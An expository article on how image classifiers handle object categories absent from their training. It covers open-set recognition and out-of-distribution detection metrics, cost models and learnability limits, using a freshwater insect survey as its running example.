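# Assuring that image classifiers behave acceptably on object categories absent from their training

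## What an image classifier does with a category it was never taught

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, such as many photographs of mayflies labelled "mayfly". The list is final once training ends, but some of the pictures the classifier later receives will show objects that are not on it. Unless its builders have added a way to refuse, the classifier gives those objects one of the listed names anyway. Researchers study this problem mostly under the headings of open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. It concerns anyone who has to show that a classifier behaves acceptably on such objects, or to judge whether somebody else has shown it. Here, a *known category* is one on the classifier's list, with labelled examples in its training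 data, and a *novel category* is one that is not on the list.

### How the forced choice arises

Inside the network, layers of arithmetic reduce the pixels to a shorter series of numbers, the *features*. A last layer turns the features into one raw score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_c is the score of category c, K is the number of categories on the list, and p_c is the share that category c receives. The shares sum to one, and people usually read them as probabilities. The denominator sums over only the K known categories.

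Suppose the list has three entries, mayfly, caddisfly and stonefly, and a picture earns the scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Mayfly therefore gets 54.6/58.3, about 94%, and the other two share the rest. Nothing in that calculation depends on the picture showing a mayfly. A water beetle that happens to earn the same three scores is also a mayfly at 94%. So is anything that scores 14, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 94% means that "mayfly" fits much better than the other two entries, which is compatible with its fitting badly. (The discarded height of the scores is a useful clue: Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that unfamiliar images tend to produce features of smaller magnitude.)

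Ordinary training does not correct this. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right category. Every training picture belongs to a category on the list, so training never rewards the network for spreading its probability across many categories.

An unfamiliar object sometimes gets middling scores in every category, so that none has a large share. But unknown inputs often fall in regions the network has learned to associate with a known category, and it then gives them that category's name with high confidence, as Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) point out in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*. In some common kinds of network, confidence even grows as an input moves further from the training data. Insects are a bad case because, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUBE*, an unlisted species often doesn't look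 odd and may have the wing shape, texture and colour of a listed one.

The obvious fix is to add an "other" category and train it on miscellaneous pictures. Well-chosen pictures can help a good deal, but the objects that belong in "other" share no common appearance for a network to learn. In a very small experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a network learned to recognize keyboards, porcupines, and an "other" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It handled bottles and cans correctly, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

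### The insect survey

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) provides the example used throughout the following sections. Scientists collect insects from fresh water to detect environmental change. They train a classifier on labelled photographs of the species that interest them. A new field sample contains those species plus some that nobody labelled, and a classifier that cannot reject an image assigns every insect to a species it was trained on. If it identifies an unlabelled species as a known mayfly, the survey overcounts the mayfly and misses the other species.

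Such errors matter because changes in the numbers of bottom-dwelling invertebrates can be an early sign of trouble in a lake or river, as *Boosting rare benthic macroinvertebrates taxa identification with one-class classification* (2020) explains. The law in many countries requires authorities to monitor these animals. Liu and colleagues want the system to raise an alarm for, say, 95% of the unlisted insects and to pass each alarm to a scientist. Checking each alarm takes the scientist's time, so the system should raise few for listed species.

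In *AquaMonitor*, Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025) photographed the invertebrates that a Finnish monitoring programme had collected from lake shores in two successive years, after expert taxonomists had identified them under the microscope. They trained classifiers on the 128 categories from 2021 and tested them on specimens from 2022. The 2022 specimens belonged to 109 categories, 24 of which were missing from the 2021 data. Those 24 categories accounted for only 72 of the 18,279 test specimens, about 0.4%. The best classifier correctly named 88% of the specimens from the 85 shared categories. It mislabelled all 72 specimens from the new categories, because it could only output category names from 2021.

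The 0.4% hardly affects a total count of midges. But the 24 categories are more than a fifth of all those found in 2022, and a survey of which species live where would miss all of them. Finland is also a mild case, because its lake fauna is well known and has few species.

Untaught categories are much more numerous in insect classification. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly on moths, gives three reasons. Most species, including an estimated 86% of those on land, have no scientific description yet. Many described species have no training data; only about 65% of the roughly two million in one global checklist have any record in the main biodiversity database. And builders often train classifiers on a regional list, which leaves out species that are well documented elsewhere.

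The third reason shows that novelty depends on how the list divides animals into categories, so a "novel category" in a survey like Impiö and colleagues' need not be a new animal. Their data put the adult and the juvenile of one beetle in separate categories. They also have separate categories for a caddisfly family, a genus within it and a species within that genus, with the coarser labels reserved for specimens that the experts could not identify further.

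### Four ways to get a doubtful name

If the classifier gives a specimen a wrong name or a low-confidence one, the specimen may belong to a **novel category**. In that case, no name on the list is correct, and the system should raise an alarm or fall back on a broader name.

An unfamiliar-looking image may show a known object under changed conditions. Impiö and colleagues drop each specimen through a small cell of ethanol past two cameras. For one subset they used stronger ethanol, and the specimens fell at a different speed. Ideally, the classifier still labels a mayfly in this subset as a mayfly. An alarm is tolerable, and perhaps even welcome if the classifier has become unreliable, but the object doesn't belong to a new category.

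It may be an **ordinary mistake between known categories**. The mayfly genus *Cloeon* was on the 2021 list, and the best classifier still misnamed all 86 of its specimens in the test. More or better training pictures are the natural remedy. (The year and some of the lakes had changed too, so part of this failure may belong under changed conditions. Real data seldom separate the two cleanly.)

**Somebody may also have altered the image**, making small changes chosen to cause the network to give a wrong answer. Few people would have reason to attack a lake survey, but where attackers exist, past error rates are a poor guide to future errors because the attacker chooses the inputs.

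Researchers call the appearance of new categories *semantic shift* and a change in how the inputs look *covariate shift*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts altered images as covariate shift, along with changes in style and setting. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different distribution than the training data, whichever kind of shift produced it. A classifier can also make ordinary mistakes on inputs from the same distribution as its training data.

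Two research fields study this problem, and they are sometimes confused. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier must name known categories correctly and reject novel ones. In *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, a detector must flag inputs from a different distribution. That sounds broader, but most of the work is about novel categories, and Yang and colleagues treat the two as the same problem for classifiers. The fields developed separately and test their methods differently. Open-set researchers hold back some categories of a dataset, while OOD researchers usually use a different dataset. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that those which did well on one tended to do well on the other.

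The tests are still not interchangeable. A different dataset introduces new categories and a new photographic style together, so a detector can score well by reacting to the style. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) uses a stricter criterion, under which an image counts as new only if it differs in meaning from the training categories, regardless of the model's uncertainty or low-level changes in the picture. This criterion is the relevant one for the insect survey because unfamiliar insects are caught in the same net and photographed by the same cameras as the rest.

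### Counting alarms

A detector gives each image a *novelty score*, which is higher the less the image looks like the known categories. The system raises an *alarm* when the score passes a threshold. If 100 of 10,000 specimens belong to novel categories, the *novelty rate*, π, is 1%.

| | Alarm | Name given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel category | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Known category | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

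The *detection rate* is the share of novel specimens that raise an alarm, here 80%, and the *miss rate* is the remaining 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of known specimens that raise an alarm, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. None of these rates depends on the novelty rate π, but *precision*, the share of alarms that are genuine, does. Only 80 of the 575 alarms the scientist has to check are genuine, a precision of 14%. At a novelty rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 64%.

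A classifier's detection rate on new categories means little without its false alarm rate on known ones. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve general-purpose AI models by asking them to identify insects and to answer "Unknown" when unsure. Claude 3 Opus tied for the best score on novel species, 88%, but it did not commit to a species for any of the known insects either.

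Papers often report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel image has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. If two novel images score 3 and 5 and three known ones score 1, 2 and 4, the novel image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. On the novel Finnish images, Impiö and colleagues got between 69% and 82%, depending on the network and the score.

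A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold a user needs. The *false positive rate at 95%* (FPR95) is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the detector handles 95% of the other group correctly. Tan and colleagues tested their detector on photographs of moths from an island in Panama, all from unlisted species and many probably new to science. They report an AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 16.1%. If the 95% refers to novel moths, then catching 95 of the 100 novel specimens in the table above would mean false alarms on nearly 1,600 known ones. Chen and colleagues instead allow 5% false alarms and report the detection rate, which suits a survey with few taxonomists to check the alarms.

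Two other measures are common. *AUPR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over thresholds and so depends on π. Tan and colleagues' figure on the same moths is only 38.8%, presumably because known images far outnumber novel ones in the test. The *open-set classification rate*, which Palechor and colleagues prefer, plots the share of known images that get their correct name against the share of novel images that are wrongly accepted as known, whereas AUROC ignores whether the names are correct.

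Papers disagree on which images count as "positive", so the meaning of FPR95 varies. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count novel images as positive, so a false positive is a known image flagged as novel. Yang and colleagues describe the reverse convention, and for Palechor and colleagues a false positive is a novel object that the classifier accepted as known. A "false positive rate of 5%" is therefore a false alarm rate in one paper and a miss rate in another. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score is reversed too, as in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses a score that is higher for known images. FPR95 and AUPR generally change with the convention.

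### What "unseen" means for a pretrained network

Most people who build image classifiers now start with a *backbone*, a network already trained on a very large collection of images, often gathered from the web, and adapt it to their own list of categories. The backbone may have been trained on thousands of photographs of a species that the list omits, so it is unclear whether that species counts as unseen.

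Chiranjeevi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "novel species". Biologists mean a species new to science, whereas the paper means one unseen by the model, with few or no labelled images in its training data. An entomologist may know such a species well. This section uses a weaker definition than either, under which a category is novel if it is missing from the classifier's list, whether or not the backbone was trained on images of it. In all three cases, the last layer has no output for the species, so softmax forces a choice among the listed categories.

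The backbone's earlier training still affects what a test proves. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage of training, so that an input can be familiar from pretraining but new to the later, narrower training. This is sensible, but it requires knowing what data went into each stage, which Chen and colleagues could find out. One of their backbones was trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection without moths. Another was BioCLIP, trained on millions of pictures of living things, so for that comparison they removed from the test every species that appeared in BioCLIP's training data. On the remaining local moths, the BioCLIP backbone reached an AUROC of 90%, against 85% for the ImageNet one. Training the backbone on related species apparently helps a detector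 even with species that were absent from that training.

If the test species had stayed in the training data, nobody could have told this benefit apart from the model recognizing species it had already seen (a form of test-set contamination). Makers of commercial models often don't disclose their training data, which leaves only indirect evidence about whether their models have seen the test images. *OODBench* (2026), a test set for models that handle both images and text, measures the overlap between its images and the training data of open models, and concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models overlap with it by no more than 5%. Applying this result to a closed model assumes that it resembles the open ones, and would not reveal a model that had trained on the insects in the test.

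## Stating what counts as acceptable behaviour

Nobody can test the claim that a classifier "handles unknown insects" until someone decides what the system should do with an unlisted insect, how often it may fail to do so, and which insects the claim covers. For the survey, a testable version might be: among specimens that this laboratory collects from Finnish lake shores and photographs with this machine, at least 95% of those from unlisted categories raise an alarm, and at most 10% of those from listed categories do. An expert with a microscope and enough specimens could check whether this is true.

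### What the system may do instead

An alarm is suitable when a person can look at the object in time and keep up with the number of alarms. A scientist can examine a dead insect weeks after the alarm, but a moving car must respond at once to an object in front of it.

When an object belongs to none of the trained categories, naming a broader category can be more useful than labelling it "unknown". *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that is trained to recognise bicycles, scooters and mopeds and encounters a penny-farthing. The system could plan around a "slow-moving vehicle", but "unknown" would give it too little information. The method arranges the categories in a tree and gives each branch an extra leaf for objects that belong to the branch but are none of its listed kinds. The probability of an unlisted cat is then the probability that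 the animal is a cat, times the probability that such a cat is none of the listed kinds. A separate network is trained for each level of the tree. Given an unlisted cat, the coarse network should still assign a high probability to "cat" while the fine network's prediction is uncertain, and the method converts that uncertainty into probability for the extra leaf. Wallin and colleagues measure an error by the number of steps in the tree between the answer and the truth. Calling an unlisted cat a lynx is one step off, and calling it a particular breed of dog is three.

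*Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, which gives each insect the most specific name whose confidence reaches 0.6. Names like "mayfly, genus unknown" or "insect, family unknown" suit a survey that reports totals for larger groups. These names can also be wrong, since the classifier may label an insect from an unlisted group "mayfly" with high confidence.

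When nobody can check, the system needs a safe default. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) point out in *FungiTastic* that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake at worst leaves the forager with nothing to eat. A mushroom app should therefore treat anything it doesn't recognize as poisonous. Warden, in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, describes a plant-disease app that mistook a computer keyboard for a damaged crop. He suggests first running a second model that looks for leaves and stops with an error message if there are none. This would reject keyboards, but not a leaf with an unlisted disease. The survey's default could be to store doubtful specimens and leave them out of the counts, though a rare listed mayfly would then look even rarer if some of its specimens were wrongly flagged as unknown.

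Some unknown objects may not need an alarm. In *Relevance Detection of Unknown Classes through Cluster Distances*, Sitaldin (2022) says that most unknown objects in military surveillance are harmless and that analysts get too many alerts. Sitaldin trained a system on road vehicles and had it sort unknown objects into relevant ones (other road vehicles) and irrelevant ones (birds), with an AUROC of 99% or more. But birds look very different from road vehicles, and separating a possible invasive species from a harmless stray would be much harder.

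### The expected loss

Let H be the harm of a miss and C the cost of an alarm. The expected loss per image is:

π × miss rate × H
+ (1 − π) × false alarm rate × C
+ (1 − π) × share of known images misnamed without an alarm × harm of a wrong name

Suppose the survey photographs 10,000 insects and the detector has a 95% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | π = 5% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
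| Novel specimens | 500 | 100 |
| Misses | 25 | 5 |
| Real alarms | 475 | 95 |
| False alarms | 950 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 3 | 1 in 11.4 |

The same detector looks tolerable in one lake and wasteful in another. The formula above charges only for false alarms, but the scientist spends time on the real ones too. If every alarm costs C, then at π = 5% the detector prevents 475 misses for 1,425 checks, which is worth it when a miss does more than three times the harm of a check. At π = 1% a miss has to be more than eleven times as bad. (This ignores any errors on listed species that the checks happen to correct.)

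The third term can easily be the largest. The best classifier in the Finnish lake survey misnamed about 12% of specimens from categories it knew. If an alarm is equally likely whether the classifier would name a specimen correctly or incorrectly, then at π = 5% about 1,026 listed insects get a wrong name and no alarm, compared with 25 unlisted ones.

Putting numbers on H and C is hard. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, note that the losses often come in different physical units, which here are hours of a taxonomist's time and distortions in a species count. Their alternative doesn't need H, C or π, which is also hard to estimate. It sets a minimum share of known images that must be named and a maximum share of novel images that may be named, then minimizes the errors among the known images that are named. Some loss formulas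 leave π implicit. The loss in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) has a weight for accepting novel inputs but no separate novelty rate, so its user has to build the rate into the weight.

All of these formulas weight every miss equally, which doesn't suit a survey that lists the species present. If 25 of the 500 novel specimens belong to one rare beetle species, a detector can miss all 25 and still detect 95% of the novel specimens. The claim should therefore state whether its 95% refers to specimens or species.

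### Averages, worst cases and single images

The statement "95% of novel specimens raise an alarm" describes an average over a stated distribution. Liu and colleagues offer a guarantee of this kind, which still holds if unlisted insects become more or less common, but not if different unlisted species turn up. The most direct evidence is a random sample of novel specimens that experts have identified. If the detector catches all of 59 such specimens, one can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, since a detector with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 less than one time in twenty (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). If it misses one, the same conclusion requires a sample of 93. To find 59 novel specimens, experts would have to identify about 5,900 insects if 1% are novel (π = 1%), and about 15,000 at the Finnish rate of 0.4%.

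A **worst case over a region of inputs** is a claim about every image in the region. One counterexample refutes it, and no number of successful tests can prove it. Relying on such a claim requires a mathematical proof and a reason to think that the region contains the objects people are worried about. The second requirement is the difficult one for novel categories. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions for a system that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft as ranges of six numbers that other instruments can measure, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. (The paper tests the system but proves nothing about it, and only 64% of the training images in its dataset met the conditions.) Nobody knows how to write "photographs of unlisted mayflies"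 as ranges of numbers. People can exactly describe, for example, every image that differs from one photograph by a tiny amount in each pixel, but a proof about that region doesn't cover a photograph of the next specimen.

The strongest claim is a **promise for each image** that any name the system gives is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects all other inputs. Dario and colleagues call this set "purely theoretical" because finding it would require the true answer for every possible input. Even checking the name given to a single insect would require someone to identify it independently, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

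An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also suggests that no detector of the usual kind could keep such a promise. The experiment trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, a detector that uses only features must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

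An average over many specimens is easily mistaken for a guarantee about each one. In the example with π = 5%, 8,575 specimens raise no alarm, and 25 of those are novel. A specimen picked at random from the 8,575 therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being novel, but the chance could be far higher for one that resembles a common unlisted species.

### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure the danger from unknown objects without having any examples of them. Each image is a point in a space of features, and many classifiers give out names arbitrarily far from any training image. Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. Everything on the dog side counts as a dog, including a raccoon far from every dog in the training data. They call the space far from known data *open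 space*, and they argue that a classifier has no good basis for recognizing anything there. *Open space risk* is the fraction of the recognized region that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the category and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both the recognized open space and the training examples of the category. If a classifier with two features labels an area of 50 as "mayfly", and 40 of that is open space, far from any mayfly in its training data, the risk is 80%. A tighter boundary that encloses an area of 20, with 10 in open space, reduces the risk to 50%. According to *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014), there is a threshold with zero open space risk, but a classifier that uses it may recognize little beyond its training examples. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize a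 weighted sum of open space risk and error on the training data.

This is a sensible thing to want from a classifier, but it says little about harm. The expected harm from misses depends on where novel images fall:

π × H × ∫ f(x) p_novel(x) dx

where p_novel is the density of novel images in the feature space. Open space risk has volume in place of that density. The justification is the principle of indifference, the idea that one should treat alternatives as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has no loss function, no class densities and no priors, and say that including them would require more assumptions about the unknown classes.

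As a result, a huge region where no insect photograph ever lands adds a lot to the risk, while a small region containing many unlisted mayflies adds almost nothing. The dogs that landed among the cats add nothing, because they aren't in open space. This omission matters for insects, since unlisted species so often resemble listed ones. Because the measure is a fraction, a classifier that recognizes half as much open space and half as much familiar space has the same risk, even though it exposes the survey to fewer misses.

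The result also depends on the choice of features. Rescaling one feature unevenly changes the volumes, even though the classifier still labels every image the same way. *Towards Open World Recognition* describes a worse case, in which the risk is small when calculated after discarding some features. The risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of features discarded.

Boult and colleagues conclude in *Learning and the Unknown* that many open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes but are still insufficient for handling them, especially in deep networks. An algorithm can satisfy a bound on volume and still have a high miss rate, so anyone judging the insect survey would also need to know the miss rate.

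### Should the alarm detect errors or novelty?

Guérin and colleagues think that safety depends on stopping the classifier's wrong answers, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal because unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error. Their classifier still named about 80% of images correctly after they had brightened them noticeably, and it is unclear whether such images should count as out-of-distribution. Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. To see how much this matters, they used the true labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector and ran it in 18 tests with novel categories. In most of the tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them mistakes between known categories.

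The figure depends on how common novel images are, and it would be much worse for the insect survey. The survey has 500 novel specimens, and the classifier misnames 12% of the 9,500 known ones, which makes 1,640 potential errors. A perfect novelty detector would stop the 500 from novel specimens, or 30%.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but two modern detectors scored the picture as much more unfamiliar. They also report that, in tests of how well detectors catch the classifier's errors, no modern method beats the simplest one, which uses the largest softmax probability. They still think finding new categories is a worthwhile separate goal, because people want to collect examples of them and teach them to the classifier.

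Guérin and colleagues' definition suits the survey quite well. It counts any name for a novel object as an error, so a novelty alarm on a truly novel insect always catches an error. If a lake's rating depends only on its total number of mayflies, giving an unlisted mayfly the name of a listed one does not affect the rating, and a monitor designed to catch only harmful errors could let it pass. The survey should probably still flag it, because somebody may later use the same data to list the lake's species, and a run of such specimens would show that the classifier's list is out of date. Some users are mainly interested in the new species. Chiranjeevi and colleagues, for example, built their benchmark around species discovery.

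A single error rate also hides the errors people know least about. The survey can use its labelled photographs to measure how often it confuses listed species, but it has few or no labelled examples of unlisted ones. In the worked example, 1,051 insects get a wrong name without an alarm. If misses on unlisted species doubled from 25 to 50, that total would rise by only about 2%.

The two goals can share one rule. Franc and colleagues prove that, if the distributions were known, the best policy would combine both kinds of evidence. When every alarm costs C, their result says to raise one if

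r(x) + (H − C) × π/(1 − π) × p_novel(x)/p_known(x) > C

where r(x) is the expected loss from naming the image if it shows a known category, and the last ratio is how much more likely such an image is among novel specimens than among known ones. When π falls from 5% to 1%, the same evidence of novelty counts about a fifth as much. In practice nobody knows p_novel, so builders have to substitute a novelty score.

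Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each kind of evidence its own score and threshold, and accept a name only if both scores pass. This made classifiers substantially more reliable when the novel images were very different from the known ones. When the novel images were similar to the known ones, as images of unlisted insects tend to be, adding a specialized novelty score to the softmax share helped only marginally.

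The dispute has softened since 2022. Guérin co-wrote Dario and colleagues' paper, which treats checks on operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model errors as complementary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that normally support it are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. Whichever monitors the survey uses, its claim needs separate limits for the miss rate on unlisted insects and for the share of listed insects misnamed without an alarm.

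## What can be guaranteed without examples of the unknown

The insect survey has many labelled photographs of listed species and none of unlisted ones. It can estimate the false alarm rate by setting some photographs aside and counting how many raise an alarm, but it cannot estimate the miss rate from these photographs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better than random guessing without an assumption about which novel images are relevant. Whatever images a detector accepts, photographs of some unlisted species might look just like them, and the detector would then miss every specimen of that species. Whoever has to show that the system is acceptable must therefore accept some assumption about insects that nobody has labelled.

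### Learning from known images only

The standard guarantee in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. We choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, say 5% each. A task is PAC learnable if some training procedure, given N examples, has at least a 95% chance of finding a rule whose error rate is within 5 percentage points of that of the best rule available to it. N may depend only on ε and δ, so the same N has to work for every distribution the examples might come from.

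Ordinary classification meets this standard for many families of rules, including neural networks of a fixed size, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. The family must not be too flexible, though. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of images that the family's rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A family with a finite VC dimension is learnable.

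Novelty detection changes the test but not the training. The learner sees only known images, then faces a mixture in which a share π comes from a distribution it has never sampled. Its error rate, or *risk*, is:

risk = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate

A *world* is a pair of distributions, one for known images and one for novel ones. The learner may be given the set of possible worlds but not which of them is real, so any guarantee must hold in all of them. An assumption about novel images rules out some of these worlds.

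### Why overlap defeats the guarantee

Fang and colleagues, in work first published in 2022 and extended in 2024, found a condition that any learnable case must satisfy when π is unknown. For every value of π:

lowest risk on the mixture = (1 − π) × lowest risk on known images + π × lowest risk on novel images

The right-hand side of the equation uses a separate best rule for each group of images. If rules are judged only on when they raise an alarm, the best rule for known images never raises one and the best rule for novel images always does, so both terms are zero. The left-hand side uses a single rule for both groups, so the equation holds only if some rule is virtually perfect on both.

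Suppose that 20% of listed specimens and 30% of unlisted ones look exactly alike, and let π be the novelty rate, the share of all specimens that are unlisted. Naming the look-alikes adds π × 30% to the risk, while raising an alarm for them adds (1 − π) × 20%. At π = 5%, naming adds 1.5% and an alarm adds 19%, so the system should name them. At π = 60%, naming adds 18% and an alarm adds 8%, so it should raise an alarm. The better choice changes at π = 40%, but photographs of listed species contain no information about π. Whichever choice the learner makes, its rule will be far from the best one at some novelty rate.

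The difficulty arises partly because π is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that learning is possible for some sets of overlapping worlds when π is fixed and known in advance. This helps only a little, because the guarantee is to come close to the best rule, and even the best rule makes mistakes when the worlds overlap this much.

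Fang and colleagues prove that overlap between images of listed and unlisted species also rules out a guarantee on AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on π. If the only unlisted species resembles a listed mayfly, mayfly-like images should get the higher novelty scores, but if it resembles a listed caddisfly, caddisfly-like images should. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so a detector can't learn from them which images to score higher.

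When novel images can look like known ones, the best choice of when to raise an alarm also depends on how well the classifier can tell the known categories apart. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example in which two known categories each make up 30% of images, a novel category makes up the other 40%, and all three look identical. A detector that only compares "known" with "novel" accepts every image, because 60% are known, and the classifier then gets 70% of all images wrong. Raising an alarm on every image gets only 60% wrong.

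### Why separation is not enough

Now suppose that no unlisted insect looks like a listed one. The two distributions then have disjoint *supports* (a distribution's support is roughly the set of images it can produce). A perfect rule exists in this case, and the question is whether a learner can find it from images of listed insects alone.

Fang and colleagues show that detection often can't be learned. No learning method can succeed in all separated worlds if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension (the property that makes ordinary classification learnable), can flag any given image as novel, and includes rules that accept infinitely many images. For fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, they show that some such network can learn detection in all separated worlds if and only if the number of possible images is finite. This result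 covers networks with an extra output for "novel" and those that apply a threshold to the softmax share or a similar score.

The number of possible digital images is finite, but this helps only because a learner could, in principle, see all of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the count of such images has about 362,500 digits. A learner could memorize its training photographs and raise an alarm for anything that isn't an exact copy of one. If the listed insects could produce m equally likely images, this learner would need about 3m photographs to bring its false alarm rate down to 5%. Two photographs of the same dead mayfly will almost certainly differ in some pixel, so in practice the learner would raise an alarm for every new photograph.

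A cleverer learner wouldn't do much better if it could assume only separation. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a "no free lunch" theorem, named after similar results in ordinary learning theory. In their setup, a random 2N of 3N images are known and the other N are novel. After N training photographs, at least half of the known images are still unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the novel ones. For at least one such split, the expected risk is at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. When π is below a third, this bound equals π, the risk of a classifier that never raises an alarm. The argument applies to a finite set of images as long as the training set is no larger than a third of it.

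The network would also have to be enormous. For a single known category, Fang and colleagues show that the family of rules must contain nearly every possible division of the images into known and novel. Storing one such rule takes about one bit for each possible image, so the finiteness result, though true, has no practical use for assurance.

### A gap too narrow to notice

The difficulty already appears when each photograph is reduced to a single number. Garov and Chaudhuri start with a world where known images are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and novel images all sit at 2. They compare it with worlds that have a narrow gap somewhere between 0 and 1, where known images never fall and all the novel images sit at one point inside the gap. (The few known images that would have fallen there move to 3.)

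Suppose the gap is 1/100,000 wide and the learner has 1,000 photographs. With 99% probability, none of them would have fallen in the gap, so the learner has the same training set in both worlds. If it gives a name to a new image at, say, 0.4, it misses every novel image in the world whose gap is at 0.4. If it raises an alarm instead, it should do the same at every other point between 0 and 1, because the gap could be anywhere, and in the first world all those alarms would be false.

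The learner could try to hedge by accepting each point with probability a. In a world with a gap, its misses alone add πa to the risk, and in the world without one, its false alarms add (1 − π)(1 − a). For any a, at least one of these amounts is π(1 − π) or more, so no learner can guarantee a lower expected risk in every world. At π = 5% this lower bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% risk of a classifier with no detector. More photographs don't lower the bound, because the possible worlds also include ones with narrower gaps.

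Fang and colleagues' result left open whether a better choice of rules would solve the problem. They conjectured that detection is learnable if the family of rules is learnable in the ordinary sense and always contains a rule that is nearly the best on both known and novel images. The worlds with gaps disprove this. In one suitable family, each rule accepts everything between 0 and 1 except a single point. This family has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it about as simple as a useful family can be.

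### What each assumption buys

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if the required number of photographs can be stated in advance, as in the PAC definition above. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner always stops eventually with a good rule, but the number of photographs it needs depends on the unknown distribution and has no limit that holds for all distributions. The uniform guarantee is much more useful for a survey with a fixed budget.

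One very cautious learner considers every world on the list that could have produced its training photographs, and accepts an image only if none of those worlds could produce it as a novel one. If the real world is on the list, this learner never misses a novel image. It can, however, raise false alarms by rejecting familiar images, and detection is learnable this way if those false alarms become rare as training photographs accumulate. If separation is the only assumption, the learner accepts only exact copies of its training photographs, but stronger assumptions let it accept more.

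| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between known and novel images | Yes | Only with a known limit on the spread of known images |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for known or for novel images | Yes | Only with a known limit on the spread of known images |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex support for known images | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
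| The same, and known images have a density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The limit on spread is the one assumption an assurer can check, at least for raw images. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so anyone can calculate the greatest possible distance between two photographs. The other assumptions concern either novel images or details of the known distribution that an assurer can't determine from any sample.

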